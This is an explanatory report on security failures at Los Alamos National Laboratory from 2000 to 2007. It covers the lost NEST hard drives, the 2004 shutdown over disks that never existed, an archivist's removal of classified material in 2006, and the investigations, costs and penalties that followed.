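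GAO told the House committee how DOE had loosened its controls on classified documents. In 1988 DOE required its sites to give each Secret document a unique number, keep a record of it and inventory it every three years. Staff needed a receipt when a document changed hands within the site, and the originator's permission to copy it. DOE ended all of these requirements for Secret Restricted Data in May 1992, and Los Alamos stopped its inventories in 1993. Top Secret documents kept some of these protections until January 1998, when DOE ended the inventories for them too. As a result, no DOE rule required an inventory of the drives in 2000, and the January audit took place only because of the year-2000 changeover.

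Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's inspection office, traced the change to a 1990 National Security Council assessment that favoured a single security programme for government and industry. The end of the Cold War had also increased the pressure to cut costs. When GAO asked DOE why it had dropped the rules in 1992, the department produced a one-page memorandum containing no explanation. In March 1999, after the Chinese espionage allegations, the directors of all three weapons laboratories urged DOE to restore the tracking of secret weapons data "as quickly as possible". DOE had apparently not acted on this by the time the drives disappeared.

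Browne thought the relaxed rules had contributed to the loss by making people less careful with classified material. Representative Tom Bliley, the committee's chairman, replied that the old rules would not have prevented it. Bliley was probably right about these two drives. DOE had never required sign-out sheets, even in 1988, and an inventory every three years could easily have missed a five-month absence. The old rules had not worked especially well either. In 1991 GAO reported that Livermore could not find more than 10,000 classified documents. Browne may still be right that the relaxed rules made people less careful, but that is hard to test.

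### Who was responsible for security

Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. To avoid interfering with the FBI, they did not talk to anyone investigators had already linked to the incident. Their report therefore describes the conditions at Los Alamos that made a loss likely, but does not establish how the drives went missing.

They found DOE's rules for protecting classified information generally "rigorous and thorough", though perhaps too numerous and confusing. They attributed the failure to staff not following the rules. Someone had taken the drives out of the vault without accounting for them, the drives had ended up behind a copier, and the team had not reported the loss in time.

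This describes the reporting rule fairly, but the vault rules less so. Browne had testified that neither DOE nor the laboratory required a record when someone took an item out of the vault but kept it in the secure area. Baker and Hamilton may have relied on the vault's own rules of use, which they cite. Podonsky's inspectors had often found that a site could comply with DOE's requirements and still protect its secrets poorly.

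Baker and Hamilton's most damaging finding was that the people involved did not agree on who was responsible for the team's security:

- Some DOE officials who directly oversaw NEST thought that the laboratory's managers were responsible.
- The NNSA's acting deputy administrator for defense programs said that his own office was.
- The laboratory's managers thought that security was essentially DOE's job, especially now that DOE had a security czar.
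- The laboratory's security staff thought that NEST was special and somehow exempt from their oversight.
- The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but a former chairman of its advisory committee on the laboratories had no idea that this was so.

As a result, Baker and Hamilton wrote, security tended to look like "someone else's problem".

They thought the czar had made the confusion worse. Habiger had authority over policy and budget but was not part of the chain of managers who ran the laboratory or NEST. In their words, his office had "the responsibility but not the authority for security". Habiger testified, for example, that he had visited X Division before the loss and seen how it handled classified material, but had not changed its procedures. When Shelby asked why, Habiger said there had been no reason to, because the procedures were the same across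 DOE and the rest of the government.

Baker and Hamilton wanted responsibility for security to run from the head of the NNSA through each level of management to the individual employee. A separate office would inspect the results. They thought security should remain part of the laboratory's own management as long as the university ran Los Alamos.

Bliley proposed almost the reverse, with the NNSA's security chief in charge of both security policy and practice at the laboratories, and the government no longer relying on contractors to decide how to protect secrets. His plan would give the work to people whose main job is security, and Congress would know whom to blame. But these people would not be running the research, and scientists might see security even more as an outsider's concern. One Los Alamos employee had already told Baker and Hamilton that the relationship with security staff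 was "totally adversarial".

### The danger of a compilation

The drives were marked Secret, one level below Top Secret, which surprised several members of Congress. Officials told Baker and Hamilton that the marking was correct because each document on the drives was Secret Restricted Data. The practice was to give a collection the marking of its most sensitive document, however many documents it contained.

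Baker and Hamilton did not dispute the markings but argued that collecting the documents in one place "qualitatively altered the risk". A thief might learn about one feature of one weapon from a single Secret document, but these drives held information that specialists had gathered so that a team could deal with a wide range of nuclear devices, and both drives would fit in a coat pocket. Baker and Hamilton recommended that DOE encrypt such collections and classify them by the sensitivity of the whole. Habiger, who called them "encyclopedic databases", also wanted DOE to reconsider how it classified them.

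DOE had known about the problem for years. In 1994, it began talks with the Defense Department on stronger controls for the most sensitive weapons data they shared. A draft report for the energy secretary recommended tighter security for such data in February 1996, but DOE did not send the Defense Department a formal proposal until December 1999. Upton pointed out that DOE could have protected its own copies better in the meantime without anyone's agreement.

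A higher marking alone would have done little, because since 1998 DOE had not required inventories of Top Secret documents either. Tighter controls could also slow a team that has to leave in a hurry. Baker and Hamilton therefore suggested that NEST consider receiving its data over secure communications links in the field, so that members would not have to carry drives.

The vault was also not the only place with this kind of information. Habiger said that many of the 26 people worked with similar data in their offices every day, and that the kit was in the vault so that the team could find it quickly. A better vault would therefore have protected the kit but left much of the same material in scientists' offices.

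### The fixes

Before the drives turned up, Browne ordered a review of all 96 of the laboratory's vaults, new lock combinations, shorter access lists and more logging of who went in and out. Staff began putting bar codes on high-capacity media that held Secret Restricted Data. Browne also ordered handprint readers for the vaults and a record of what people removed from them. On 19 June Richardson told all the weapons laboratories to log entries and exits at their classified vaults and to encrypt certain media.

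Baker and Hamilton supported most of these steps. They also wanted to limit access to people with a clear need to know and to stop programmes from sharing vaults, since NEST had kept its kit in a vault with another programme's material.

With bar codes and regular checks, the laboratory might have noticed the loss earlier. With a log, investigators would have had fewer people to question. Encryption would have protected the data from an outsider who got hold of the drives, but not from a team member who knew how to unlock them. Representative Bart Stupak complained that the laboratory's new bar codes would help it count its items but would not show who had them.

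Podonsky recommended that DOE restore formal tracking for Top Secret and Secret weapons data and write this and other changes into its permanent orders as soon as possible. GAO's witnesses said this was important because, although DOE usually accepted GAO's recommendations and took corrective action, the problem often came back a year or two later. After GAO's 1991 report on missing documents, for example, DOE promised tighter controls but began to remove them a year later.

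### Punishment and the willingness to report

In 1999 Richardson had introduced a "zero tolerance" policy for security violations. Baker and Hamilton advised DOE to drop it. Managers depend on employees to report lapses that often nobody else knows about. An employee who expects a reprimand may still report a mistake, but one who fears prison will probably keep quiet. Managers then hear about fewer lapses and cannot correct their causes. Baker and Hamilton still wanted the government to prosecute real crimes, but they warned that treating lapses in general as crimes would lead employees to hide them.

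They heard support for this when they met X Division and NEST members on 8 August. One employee said that three or four years earlier DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged people to report more violations, but that after reports rose sharply, officials "started coming after us". Another said that if the government wanted the truth about the drives, it should offer an amnesty with a reasonable administrative punishment.

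Employees also described FBI agents and crime-scene tape in their workplace, and colleagues who had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One summed up the policy as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Another claimed that the laboratory had lost half of its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment, though Baker and Hamilton did not say whether they had checked the figure. They called the damage to morale and productivity the most worrying known consequence of the affair. Congress added to the strain with a bill that required polygraph tests for about 5,000 more weapons laboratory employees, according to AIP's *Report Finds Declining Morale at Nuclear Weapons Lab* (2000).

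Fear is a plausible reason why the two NEST members did not report the missing drives for three weeks. When they discovered the loss, their former colleague Wen Ho Lee was in jail and facing a possible life sentence over classified data. But Baker and Hamilton did not interview the two members, and there are other possible reasons for the delay. A wildfire was threatening the members' town at the time, and they may have hoped that the drives would turn up.

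Representative John Dingell, by contrast, said that no one had been disciplined for the laboratory's weak computer security in 1999, and asked why anyone should expect punishment now. He and five other Democrats on the House committee urged Richardson to end the University of California's contract. Both Dingell and the employees had a point, because Lee was in jail while, by Dingell's account, the people responsible for the weak controls had escaped punishment.

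DOE could have met both concerns by treating people who reported a loss promptly with leniency and punishing those who hid one. The university partly took this approach. The reporter William J. Broad wrote that it proposed to discipline employees because the laboratory's director did not learn of the loss for three weeks. Laboratory officials had expected to fire at least one person, but Jennifer McKee of the Albuquerque Journal reported that nobody would lose a job. The university would not say whom it had punished or how, according to CBS News' *Los Alamos Scientists Disciplined*, so other employees could learn little from the outcome.

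### How the inquiry ended

In June 2000, the FBI was concentrating on three weapons scientists who appeared to have acted together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos Lab Probe Focuses on 3 Scientists* (2000). On 21 June, Richardson told senators that a handful of X Division employees had given investigators conflicting statements and that a grand jury was investigating the case. Investigators had also lifted fingerprints from the drives' wrappings. But News On 6's *No Espionage Evidence at Los Alamos* (2000) reported that they had found no evidence of espionage and no sign that the drives had left the laboratory.

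The FBI closed its investigation in January 2001, after seven months. It found no evidence that outsiders were involved or that anyone had compromised the information, but Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) reports that the bureau could not determine who had moved the drives. A year later the U.S. Attorney's office closed its own inquiry without charging anyone, according to POGO's *Missing Computer Data at Los Alamos* (2002), a notice from a group that monitors government misconduct.

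Investigators never publicly established who took the drives out of the vault, when, or why. Baker and Hamilton did not know whether the drives had been in the copy room all along or someone had put them back there. No one could rule out that the drives had been copied. Browne said new computer controls made it impossible to copy them at the laboratory. But he acknowledged that one of the people with free access to the vault could have copied them at home, Orr reported in *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says*. Representative Ed Bryant told the House committee that someone could have copied the data in a way investigators might never detect.

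## 2001 to 2005: missing disks, a laboratory shutdown and a new contractor

After the two hard drives turned up behind a photocopier in 2000, Los Alamos put bar codes on its stored drives and made people sign them out, according to POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*. The laboratory could then look an item up in its records instead of relying on someone's memory. But it continued to lose track of disks, and in July 2004 its director stopped nearly all work there, partly because two disks seemed to be missing, though they had probably never existed.

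### How the tracking worked

The system covered "accountable" media, which held Secret Restricted Data, Top Secret information or other specially sensitive material. Each item had a bar code, and a custodian entered its number in the inventory. University of California policy required staff to check their holdings at least once a year and report anything missing.

G. Peter Nanos, a retired vice admiral who became the laboratory's director in 2003, described the system's weaknesses to Congress in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). More than 4,500 employees had direct daily access to accountable media, which were kept in 733 rooms in 89 buildings before the shutdown. Many custodians did the job part-time, with little authority and no specific training, and they worked for the same divisions whose media they controlled.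 Without a standard tracking system, an item could drop out of the records when it moved between divisions.

GAO later reported that in November 2003, Los Alamos staff moving media to another building could not account for nine items. The university put the number at ten and halted some computer operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. DOE concluded that someone had probably destroyed the items before the move. In March 2004, the laboratory found that staff had destroyed another disk without the proper paperwork. POGO described a similar case in which the laboratory told DOE that it had destroyed a missing hard drive but had no evidence that it had done so.

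The explanation for the 2003 loss is plausible, because the laboratory had meant to destroy those disks. But only a record of the destruction can show that they were destroyed rather than stolen.

After the 2003 losses, Los Alamos counted its media, moved data to secure networks and destroyed disks it no longer needed, which left about 35,000 pieces of media. On 30 June 2004, staff at Sandia Labs also reported that they could not find a classified floppy disk, supplied by a military organisation, during an inventory.

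### The order to stop work

On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate student who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July, and the next day he shut down the laboratory except for activities that managers designated critical. Employees still had to come to work. Thousands joined the search for the disks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

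Nanos was reacting to more than the two July incidents. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal 2002, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Nanos told Congress most of the earlier media losses had been honest mistakes, but he thought the July case was a behaviour problem. Laboratory officials said employees in both July incidents had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened.

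He could have shut down less of the laboratory. The manager of the NNSA's site office had already discussed with the laboratory a series of limited shutdowns at individual facilities, though they had not agreed on a plan. When managers sorted the laboratory's work by risk, they put 341 of its 384 activities in the lowest category, which included administration and unclassified computing. The site office manager nevertheless supported the wider shutdown.

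On 23 July the deputy energy secretary ordered every DOE site with accountable media to stop using the media until the site had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed use within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million.

### How two unused bar codes became missing disks

By 10 August investigators suspected that the disks had never existed, as Kestenbaum (2004), in *Classified Los Alamos Data May Not Be Missing*, reported. DOE announced the same conclusion in January 2005, and the FBI's separate investigation supported it, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Nanos told Congress that the laboratory now knew this "with high confidence". From his testimony and a memo by Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow, which The Spokesman-Review quoted, the sequence was roughly this:

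1. A custodian issued two bar codes for disks that someone expected to make, and entered the numbers in the inventory immediately.
2. Nobody made the disks. The employee who had the bar codes did not realise that they were accountable, and staff destroyed them without telling the custodian.
3. In April 2004 the custodians did not carry out the annual inventory properly and falsified the record. Their managers certified that everything was there.
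4. In July employees looked for the two disks and could not find them.

The April record did the most damage. Without it, investigators might quickly have asked whether anyone had ever made the disks, but they had a signed document indicating that the disks had existed three months earlier. An honest count in April would probably have exposed the mistake before anyone raised an alarm.

The disks had never existed, which was good news for national security but did not vindicate the laboratory. Managers are supposed to be able to use an inventory to detect missing secrets, but with this one they could not tell a missing disk from an unused bar code. That flaw caused the false alarm in 2004. It can also help a thief, because managers who know that some entries are for disks that never existed can dismiss a real loss as a clerical error. And if an employee made a disk and never registered it,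 nobody doing an inventory would know to look for it.

Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, told the House committee that the problem was essentially that it had taken several months to work out what had happened. His agency had also missed the warning signs. The site office had known about the laboratory's safety problems, but its security staff were surprised by the weaknesses the investigation uncovered. Brooks then visited six sites and found that federal security experts at some of them spent much of their time reading reports instead of watching the work. Some site managers thought of security as somebody else's problem, an attitude Baker and Hamilton had found at Los Alamos four years earlier. Brooks replaced two of the six senior security officials.

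Nanos fired three employees and suspended four others without pay, including the division leader, who also lost that post. The NNSA withheld $5.8 million of the $8.7 million performance fee the university could have earned for 2004. The Los Angeles Times (2005) put the cut at $5.1 million, but it also reported that the university kept about a third of the fee, which fits the higher figure. The department called the cut the largest such penalty ever imposed on a national laboratory.

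### What the shutdown cost

Low-risk work had resumed by 18 August 2004, but the last hazardous operations did not return to normal until 27 May 2005, more than ten months after the order. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The NNSA's estimate was $370 million, which it described as an upper bound.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
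| Labour on support work | 23 | Included in the next row |
| Support costs charged to the halted programmes | 0 | 154 |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

The estimates differ mainly in how they treat units that were partly back at work. GAO illustrated this with an imaginary unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40 percent of it on low-risk work, 50 percent on medium-risk and 10 percent on high-risk. Once the low-risk work resumes, the laboratory's method counts $6,000 a day as a cost of the shutdown. After the medium-risk work resumes, it counts $1,000. The NNSA's method counts the full $10,000 until all the work has resumed.

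The other difference was support costs, such as management and administration. The laboratory counted these only while support staff were idle, and left out the time they later spent supporting programmes that were still shut. Including that time would have brought its estimate to about $155 million.

GAO could not calculate the cost of the shutdown because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on it. The site office had told the laboratory to track the costs on 30 July 2004. The laboratory estimated them instead, arguing that tracking would need more than 4,000 new accounting codes and would distract staff from reopening the laboratory. When the NNSA later asked employees to correct their old time records, the laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million. The real figure is probably between the two estimates, although neither expressly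 included the later cost of fixing problems found during the shutdown or of making up delayed work.

Taxpayers paid most of the cost of the shutdown. Under the contract, the NNSA reimbursed the university's reasonable costs, and it judged almost all the shutdown costs to be reasonable. It proposed to refuse $14.3 million, including $8 million in staff costs for the first two days, but the two sides were still disputing this in November 2005. Even if the university had lost the dispute, the refused costs and the fee cut together would have totaled about $20 million. Joe Barton, the Republican chairman of the House committee, supported the shutdown but blamed it on the university's mismanagement and wanted the university to pay at least part of the cost.

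### What it fixed and what it delayed

Before low-risk work could restart, supervisors had to meet each employee individually and confirm that they were committed to the safety and security rules. Riskier activities needed a self-assessment, a review by a board of laboratory and federal officials, and approval from Nanos and the site office manager. The reviews found 430 problems that staff had to correct before restarting and another 3,047 that they could correct later.

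During the shutdown the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries, with 14 smaller branches near the places where people worked. The number of storage rooms fell from 733 to 37. About 40 trained custodians now controlled the media, and they reported to the security division instead of the research divisions. At first they had to count everything daily, but in February 2005 the NNSA allowed weekly counts.

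This was a better remedy than reminding people again to follow the rules, because the system now depended on far fewer people following them correctly. Nanos expected the laboratory to have fewer than 2,000 accountable pieces by the end of fiscal 2006, but it still had more than twice that many in early 2008.

The work that suffered most was on nuclear weapons, since it involved the most hazardous facilities:

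- The design review for the refurbished W76 warhead finished three months late.
- Repairs to a facility that takes X-ray images of test implosions fell six months behind.
- Sandia could not build 300 planned neutron generators, a component of every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos had stopped supplying parts for them.
- A project to dispose of surplus weapons material lost an estimated $14 million.
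- The International Atomic Energy Agency sent some inspectors into the field without training that they would have received at Los Alamos.

Laboratory and NNSA managers said that almost all the programmes had caught up by the end of fiscal 2005. The programmes did this partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse results or change a design if something went wrong. The managers had an interest in reporting a recovery, but a senior Navy official also said he was confident that the W76 would be ready on time.

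Some employees made good use of the shutdown. Managers told GAO that scientists barred from hazardous work wrote papers, planned projects and dealt with a backlog of lower-priority tasks. The group that simulated weapons on computers completed an overdue software review, but then worked overtime to get back on schedule.

Laboratory officials attributed the underlying problem to a long-standing attitude that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary, rather than to a shortage of rules or ignorance of them. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental requirements as an obstacle to their science. This attitude helps explain why someone would sign for an inventory that nobody had properly done, but not management's decision to give the job to part-time custodians with little authority.

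The individual meetings may have had little effect on attitudes. In June 2005 two employees inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one of them went to hospital but did not report it to management for seven weeks.

### A new operator

In 2003, DOE decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition. GAO attributed the decision to systemic management problems that the University of California had not adequately addressed. The disks that turned out never to have existed were reported missing after that decision, so they cannot have been the reason for it.

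Los Alamos also had a purchasing scandal in 2002 and 2003. A House subcommittee held three hearings on it in the spring of 2003, and Barton said they had revealed weaknesses and "outright fraud" in the laboratory's purchasing and inventory controls. The scandal involved ordinary goods rather than secrets, but it raised the same doubt about whether managers knew what they had. In 2005 Barton cited an audit that had found 21 unauthorised sheds at the laboratory containing millions of dollars' worth of supplies, apparently gathered outside the normal controls. He thought a new contractor was probably the only real chance to start solving the laboratory's problems.

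In December 2005 DOE awarded the contract to Los Alamos National Security, a company the university had formed with Bechtel National, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International.

The NNSA invited bidders for the new contract to propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, at least six times the performance fee available to the university in 2004. Thirty percent of the fee was fixed and the rest depended on performance. The contract would last seven years, and good yearly ratings could extend it to 20. The operator also had to set up a contractor assurance system.

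GAO objected that the operator could qualify for a one-year contract extension with a score of 85 percent, whereas Sandia's contractor needed 90 percent, the level DOE called "outstanding". The NNSA replied that an operator scoring 85 percent would also have to meet further criteria, and that only the head of the NNSA could grant the extension. But a general score is a weak incentive to protect secrets if good scientific work can offset poor security, and the part of the fee tied directly to security ratings was small.

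The new company took over in June 2006. Four months later, police searching a home in Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory.

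## 2006 to 2009: classified documents in a contractor employee's home

On 17 October 2006 Los Alamos police answered a report of a fight at a trailer park and arrested a man wanted for violating his probation. He was renting a room from Jessica Quintana, a 22-year-old archivist who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor until a few weeks earlier. Officers found drug equipment in the home. They also found three thumb drives that apparently had the laboratory's property markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos confirms data breach*. The police called the FBI, and agents who searched the home three days later found classified printouts.

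Quintana had taken the material home almost 12 weeks before, and nobody at the laboratory had noticed. The bar codes and inventories that Los Alamos had introduced after earlier losses could not have revealed the removal, because she took copies and left the originals in place.

### What she took and why

On 15 May 2007 Quintana pleaded guilty to knowingly removing classified information, a misdemeanour. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007), she admitted that on 27 July 2006 she printed pages of classified documents and copied other classified information to a thumb drive. She then put the pages and the drive in a backpack and took them home.

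Quintana admitted in her plea that the removal took place in July, which makes that date the most reliable. Swartz, in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*, put it in June, and Quintana's lawyer, Stephen Aarons, put it in August. The new operator, Los Alamos National Security, had taken over the laboratory on 1 June, so it was already in charge on any of these dates.

In Fox News' *Watchdog Group Los Alamos Security Breach Bigger Than Thought*, Aarons said that Quintana had a deadline for an index of the documents she had scanned, so she took home copies of their front pages to work on. He said she meant to destroy the paper copies but forgot about them, and that she had shown the material to nobody and had not transferred the files to another computer. This explanation comes from her defence lawyer, but it fits the timing, because the scanning project ended in August 2006. Prosecutors did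 not charge her with passing secrets to anyone.

She faced up to a year in jail and a $100,000 fine. Swartz reported that the court gave her two years' probation.

Accounts also differ on how much she took. The most detailed count comes from a memo that Nuclear Watch New Mexico, an activist group, obtained and publicised. POGO's *From One Lab to Another* gives the memo's figures as 408 classified documents on three thumb drives and 228 printed pages. Nuclear Watch could not verify the memo, which appeared to summarise a government briefing. POGO wrote that it had independently confirmed the memo, but two unnamed NNSA officials told reporters it contained "significant errors", though they did not reject it outright. Aarons put the number of pages at about 200 and said only one of the three drives held laboratory material. Friedman, the Inspector General, reported one drive and several hundred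 pages, and a later Fox News report put the number of pages at more than 1,000.

POGO suggested that this might be the laboratory's worst breach since the Rosenbergs, the couple executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. It pointed out that Quintana's clearance covered information on how to bypass the locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a weapon, though that is not evidence that she took any such information home. Laboratory officials told reporters that none of the material was Top Secret and that most of it was 20 to 30 years old and classified at the lowest levels, according to CBS News' *Ex-Los Alamos Worker To Face 1 Charge*. DOE took a more serious view, stating that some of the documents were Secret and contained critical national security information.

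### The controls that should have stopped her

Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman asked Friedman to investigate. Friedman's staff interviewed more than 80 people and examined the vault-type room where Quintana had worked. The room contained a library of classified media, a large store of documents and racks of classified computers. In September 2005 the laboratory had begun scanning classified documents there so that weapons designers could search them electronically, one of 95 such archiving projects at Los Alamos.

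Those computers had USB and FireWire ports, which connect portable drives. Nobody had disabled or secured any of the ports on the machines in the racks, so anyone who could reach them could copy files to a thumb drive. Elsewhere in the laboratory, staff had covered ports with tamper-evident tape or blocked them with software, but the laboratory had no common method. In March and April 2006, a group of its computer specialists discussed the problem by email, and one wrote that it "would be a simple matter" to plug a recording device into an open port. The site office received copies of these emails three or four months before Quintana used her thumb drive.

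Locked racks would have put the ports out of reach. The laboratory had bought racks with locks after a security incident in 2002, but officials later decided not to lock the ones inside vaults and vault-type rooms, reasoning that they held no removable media. Staff with no authority to administer the computers routinely opened the racks to reset them, so a colleague who saw Quintana beside an open rack would have had little reason to be suspicious. Friedman concluded that locking the racks would most likely have prevented the removal of the electronic files. It would also have cost little, because the laboratory already had the racks.

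Even with the racks locked, she could have printed documents, because the laboratory gave every user access to the printer, whatever their duties. Her job was to scan and index documents, and laboratory officials agreed that she had no need to print them. The printer was fast, double-sided and connected to the classified network. Co-workers told investigators that the room was too noisy for them to hear it running, so she could have used it unnoticed.

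The room also contained equipment that federal security officials had never approved. They are supposed to approve a security plan listing a classified computer system's equipment before the system goes into use, but the plan for this room left out the printer, an unclassified computer, a government scanner and three scanners that the subcontractor had brought in. At least one unclassified computer in the room had working ports and an internet connection, so someone could also have moved classified files onto it and sent them anywhere.

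Contradictory instructions had contributed to this. The laboratory's purchasing staff required the subcontractor to supply its own scanners, although NNSA policy prohibited connecting privately owned equipment to the classified network. One laboratory official said that an NNSA official had given instructions to leave such devices out of security plans, but the NNSA official denied it. Laboratory officials had allowed the scanners into the room without the required checks, although there is no sign that Quintana used them to take anything out. The person who installed one of them thought that it posed no security risk, and did not test it, tell superiors beforehand or add it to the security plan, although laboratory policy required all three.

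#### Thin supervision

The security officer for that classified network was responsible for about 150 active users across 22 square miles. The officer seldom visited the room, did no tests there and did not know about the scanning project. Deputies whom the officer considered inexperienced did nearly all of the work. They also administered the computers, so they were checking their own work, and one was away from the room about half the time. The laboratory asked its organisations how common this arrangement was, and about 80 percent replied. Of the people they identified, 62 percent could be in a position to supervise themselves.

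The laboratory tried to compensate by having administrators from other groups help test security plans. Some helped test this room in June 2006, a month before the removal. They overlooked the risk from the open ports, the equipment missing from the plan and the subcontractor's scanners.

Federal supervision was even weaker. In fiscal 2005 and 2006 the site office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time people to review the contractor's computer systems. They read the security plans but had no time to visit the rooms and check whether the plans were accurate. In September 2006, the month before the police went to Quintana's home, Friedman's office reported that NNSA site offices were not managing computer security adequately. The NNSA replied that its existing arrangements were sufficient.

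DOE's independent inspectors normally examined the classified computers every two years, but had not done so for about four years. They attributed much of the delay to the 2004 shutdown, a pause in reviews during the change of contractor, and their work on a programme to improve computer security across the department. All three were at least partly responses to earlier security failures, and they delayed an inspection that might have found the open ports.

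#### The door and the clearance

A search at the exit was the last chance to stop Quintana, but CBS News' *How Nuke Secrets Left Los Alamos* reported, citing unnamed sources, that nobody checked her backpack that day or any other. The sources also said she had been locked in the vault more than once and had to pound on the door because nobody knew she was inside. DOE later ordered the laboratory to inspect people entering and leaving its vault-type rooms, which suggests the laboratory's earlier inspection practice had been lax.

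Friedman also examined how DOE had handled Quintana's clearance and recommended improvements in how the department investigates and evaluates applicants. Censors blacked out that part of the published report, so the public cannot tell what he thought had gone wrong. CBS News's sources said she had received a top-secret clearance at 18. According to the memo that POGO described, she was not in the department's drug-testing programme because one of its main criteria was working with weapons-grade nuclear material in weapons quantities, so an archivist with access to weapons data could face fewer checks than someone who handled plutonium.

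### The 1999 order and the root cause

In 1999, as part of his Nine-Point Plan, Richardson ordered that this kind of copying be made physically impossible, including through controls on any port that could be used to download files. If Los Alamos had followed that order in every room, Quintana could not have used her thumb drive.

DOE's Albuquerque office imposed the order on the three laboratories it then supervised, but neither DOE nor the NNSA made it permanent by writing it into their own computer security rules. Inspectors reported in September 2006 that DOE had not updated its policies for protecting national security computer systems since 1999. Thumb drives went on sale in 2000, and a laboratory that had dealt with its tape and disk drives still had to deal with several USB ports on each new machine.

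Laboratory managers blamed a shortage of money for some of the weaknesses. When Los Alamos National Security took over, it found that the University of California had not carried out most of the NNSA's computer security requirements, and said it could not afford to do so quickly. On 27 September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned in a joint letter that a coming 30 percent cut in computer security funding would endanger both classified and unclassified information. Money does not explain the failures in this case very well, though the directors may have been right about the budget as a whole. The laboratory could have locked the racks it already had, and withholding printer access from someone who does not need it costs almost nothing.

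Friedman found that the weak controls had made the removal possible, but that Quintana's clear violations of security procedures "appear to have been the root cause". He thought she had consciously disregarded her training.

The new operator also analysed the incident and reached a somewhat different conclusion from DOE's investigators. DOE's *Compliance Order Requiring Classified Information Security Corrective Measures* (2007) summarises the company's analysis, which identified the employee's deliberate violation of at least 11 security requirements as the direct cause and the laboratory's failure to apply its security management system consistently to classified work as the root cause. DOE's investigators blamed poor security practices, a weak computer security programme and managers who had paid too little attention to the scanning project. They concluded that proper attention from management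 could have prevented the incident.

The disagreement is partly about words, since nobody disputed that Quintana had broken the rules on purpose or that the controls were weak. But the choice of root cause affects the remedy. If the cause was one employee's decision, the remedy is to punish her and retrain everyone else. Richardson's order had assumed that some employees would break the rules, which is why he wanted machines that could not copy files. Aarons described Quintana as an archivist behind on her work who used the most obvious method available. A spy in the same room could have used the same port, and would not have left the drive where the police might find it.

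### The penalties

In January 2007 Bodman asked Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, to resign. On 13 July 2007 the NNSA proposed penalties of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for Los Alamos National Security. The larger penalty was the biggest DOE had ever assessed, according to GovTech's *Department of Energy Initiates Formal Enforcement Action in Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

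Kaplan reported that the university objected that its contract had ended before the incident and that Quintana had not been its employee. The NNSA rejected this defence in September. In its *Final Notice of Violation* (2007), the agency held that the violations had resulted from security controls the university had established. The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, quoted the NNSA as writing that the university "may not escape liability" on the grounds that someone had exploited weaknesses in those controls shortly after it left.

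The university settled in December 2007. It paid $2.8 million instead of $3 million, accepted responsibility for the violations and gave up its right to challenge them in court (NNSA, 2007). It also acknowledged that it could and should have provided further protections. According to the Daily Nexus, another student newspaper, the university said it would pay from its revenues under the government contract to run Los Alamos.

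The new company received a preliminary notice proposing a $300,000 penalty, so the $300,000 should not be counted as money it paid. But Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* describes the amount as a fine the company had received.

The departed operator faced a penalty ten times larger than that of the new company, which was in charge on the day. There was a case for the difference, because the new company had been there for only eight weeks and had inherited the open ports. But it was the new company whose future behaviour DOE needed to influence, and $300,000 was a small sum for that purpose. It was less than 1 percent of the lowest maximum fee that the NNSA had invited bidders to propose for a single year.

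### The compliance order

Bodman's compliance order of 12 July 2007 was a stronger measure. It had 14 numbered actions with deadlines, and the company risked daily fines if it missed them. These were some of the main ones:

| Deadline | What Los Alamos National Security had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Improve employees' attitudes to protecting classified information and managers' leadership on it |
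| 1 August 2007 | Set up a certification programme for vault-type rooms, including inspections of people entering and leaving |
| 11 August 2007 | Analyse every recorded deficiency in information and computer security since 1999 |
| 10 September 2007 | Write a single plan to correct the critical problems |
| 28 September 2007 | Open the prototype "super vault-type room" |
| 31 March 2008 | Carry out all of the NNSA's computer security policies |
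| 12 December 2008 | Obtain fresh approval for every classified computer system |

The order dealt with the faults in Quintana's room more directly than the fines did. Bodman wanted the company to address its reliance on "administrative rather than engineered security controls", meaning rules that people have to follow rather than equipment that prevents violations. He also told the company to consider the risks of new technology, which DOE's policies had neglected since 1999. The order also called for attitudes to improve immediately, which was the hardest instruction to enforce because inspectors cannot measure whether attitudes have improved by a given date.

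Bodman also required outsiders to confirm that the company's work was complete and effective. But the order set their final report for 12 February 2008, ten months before the last deadline in the table, so they could not have confirmed by then that all the work was complete.

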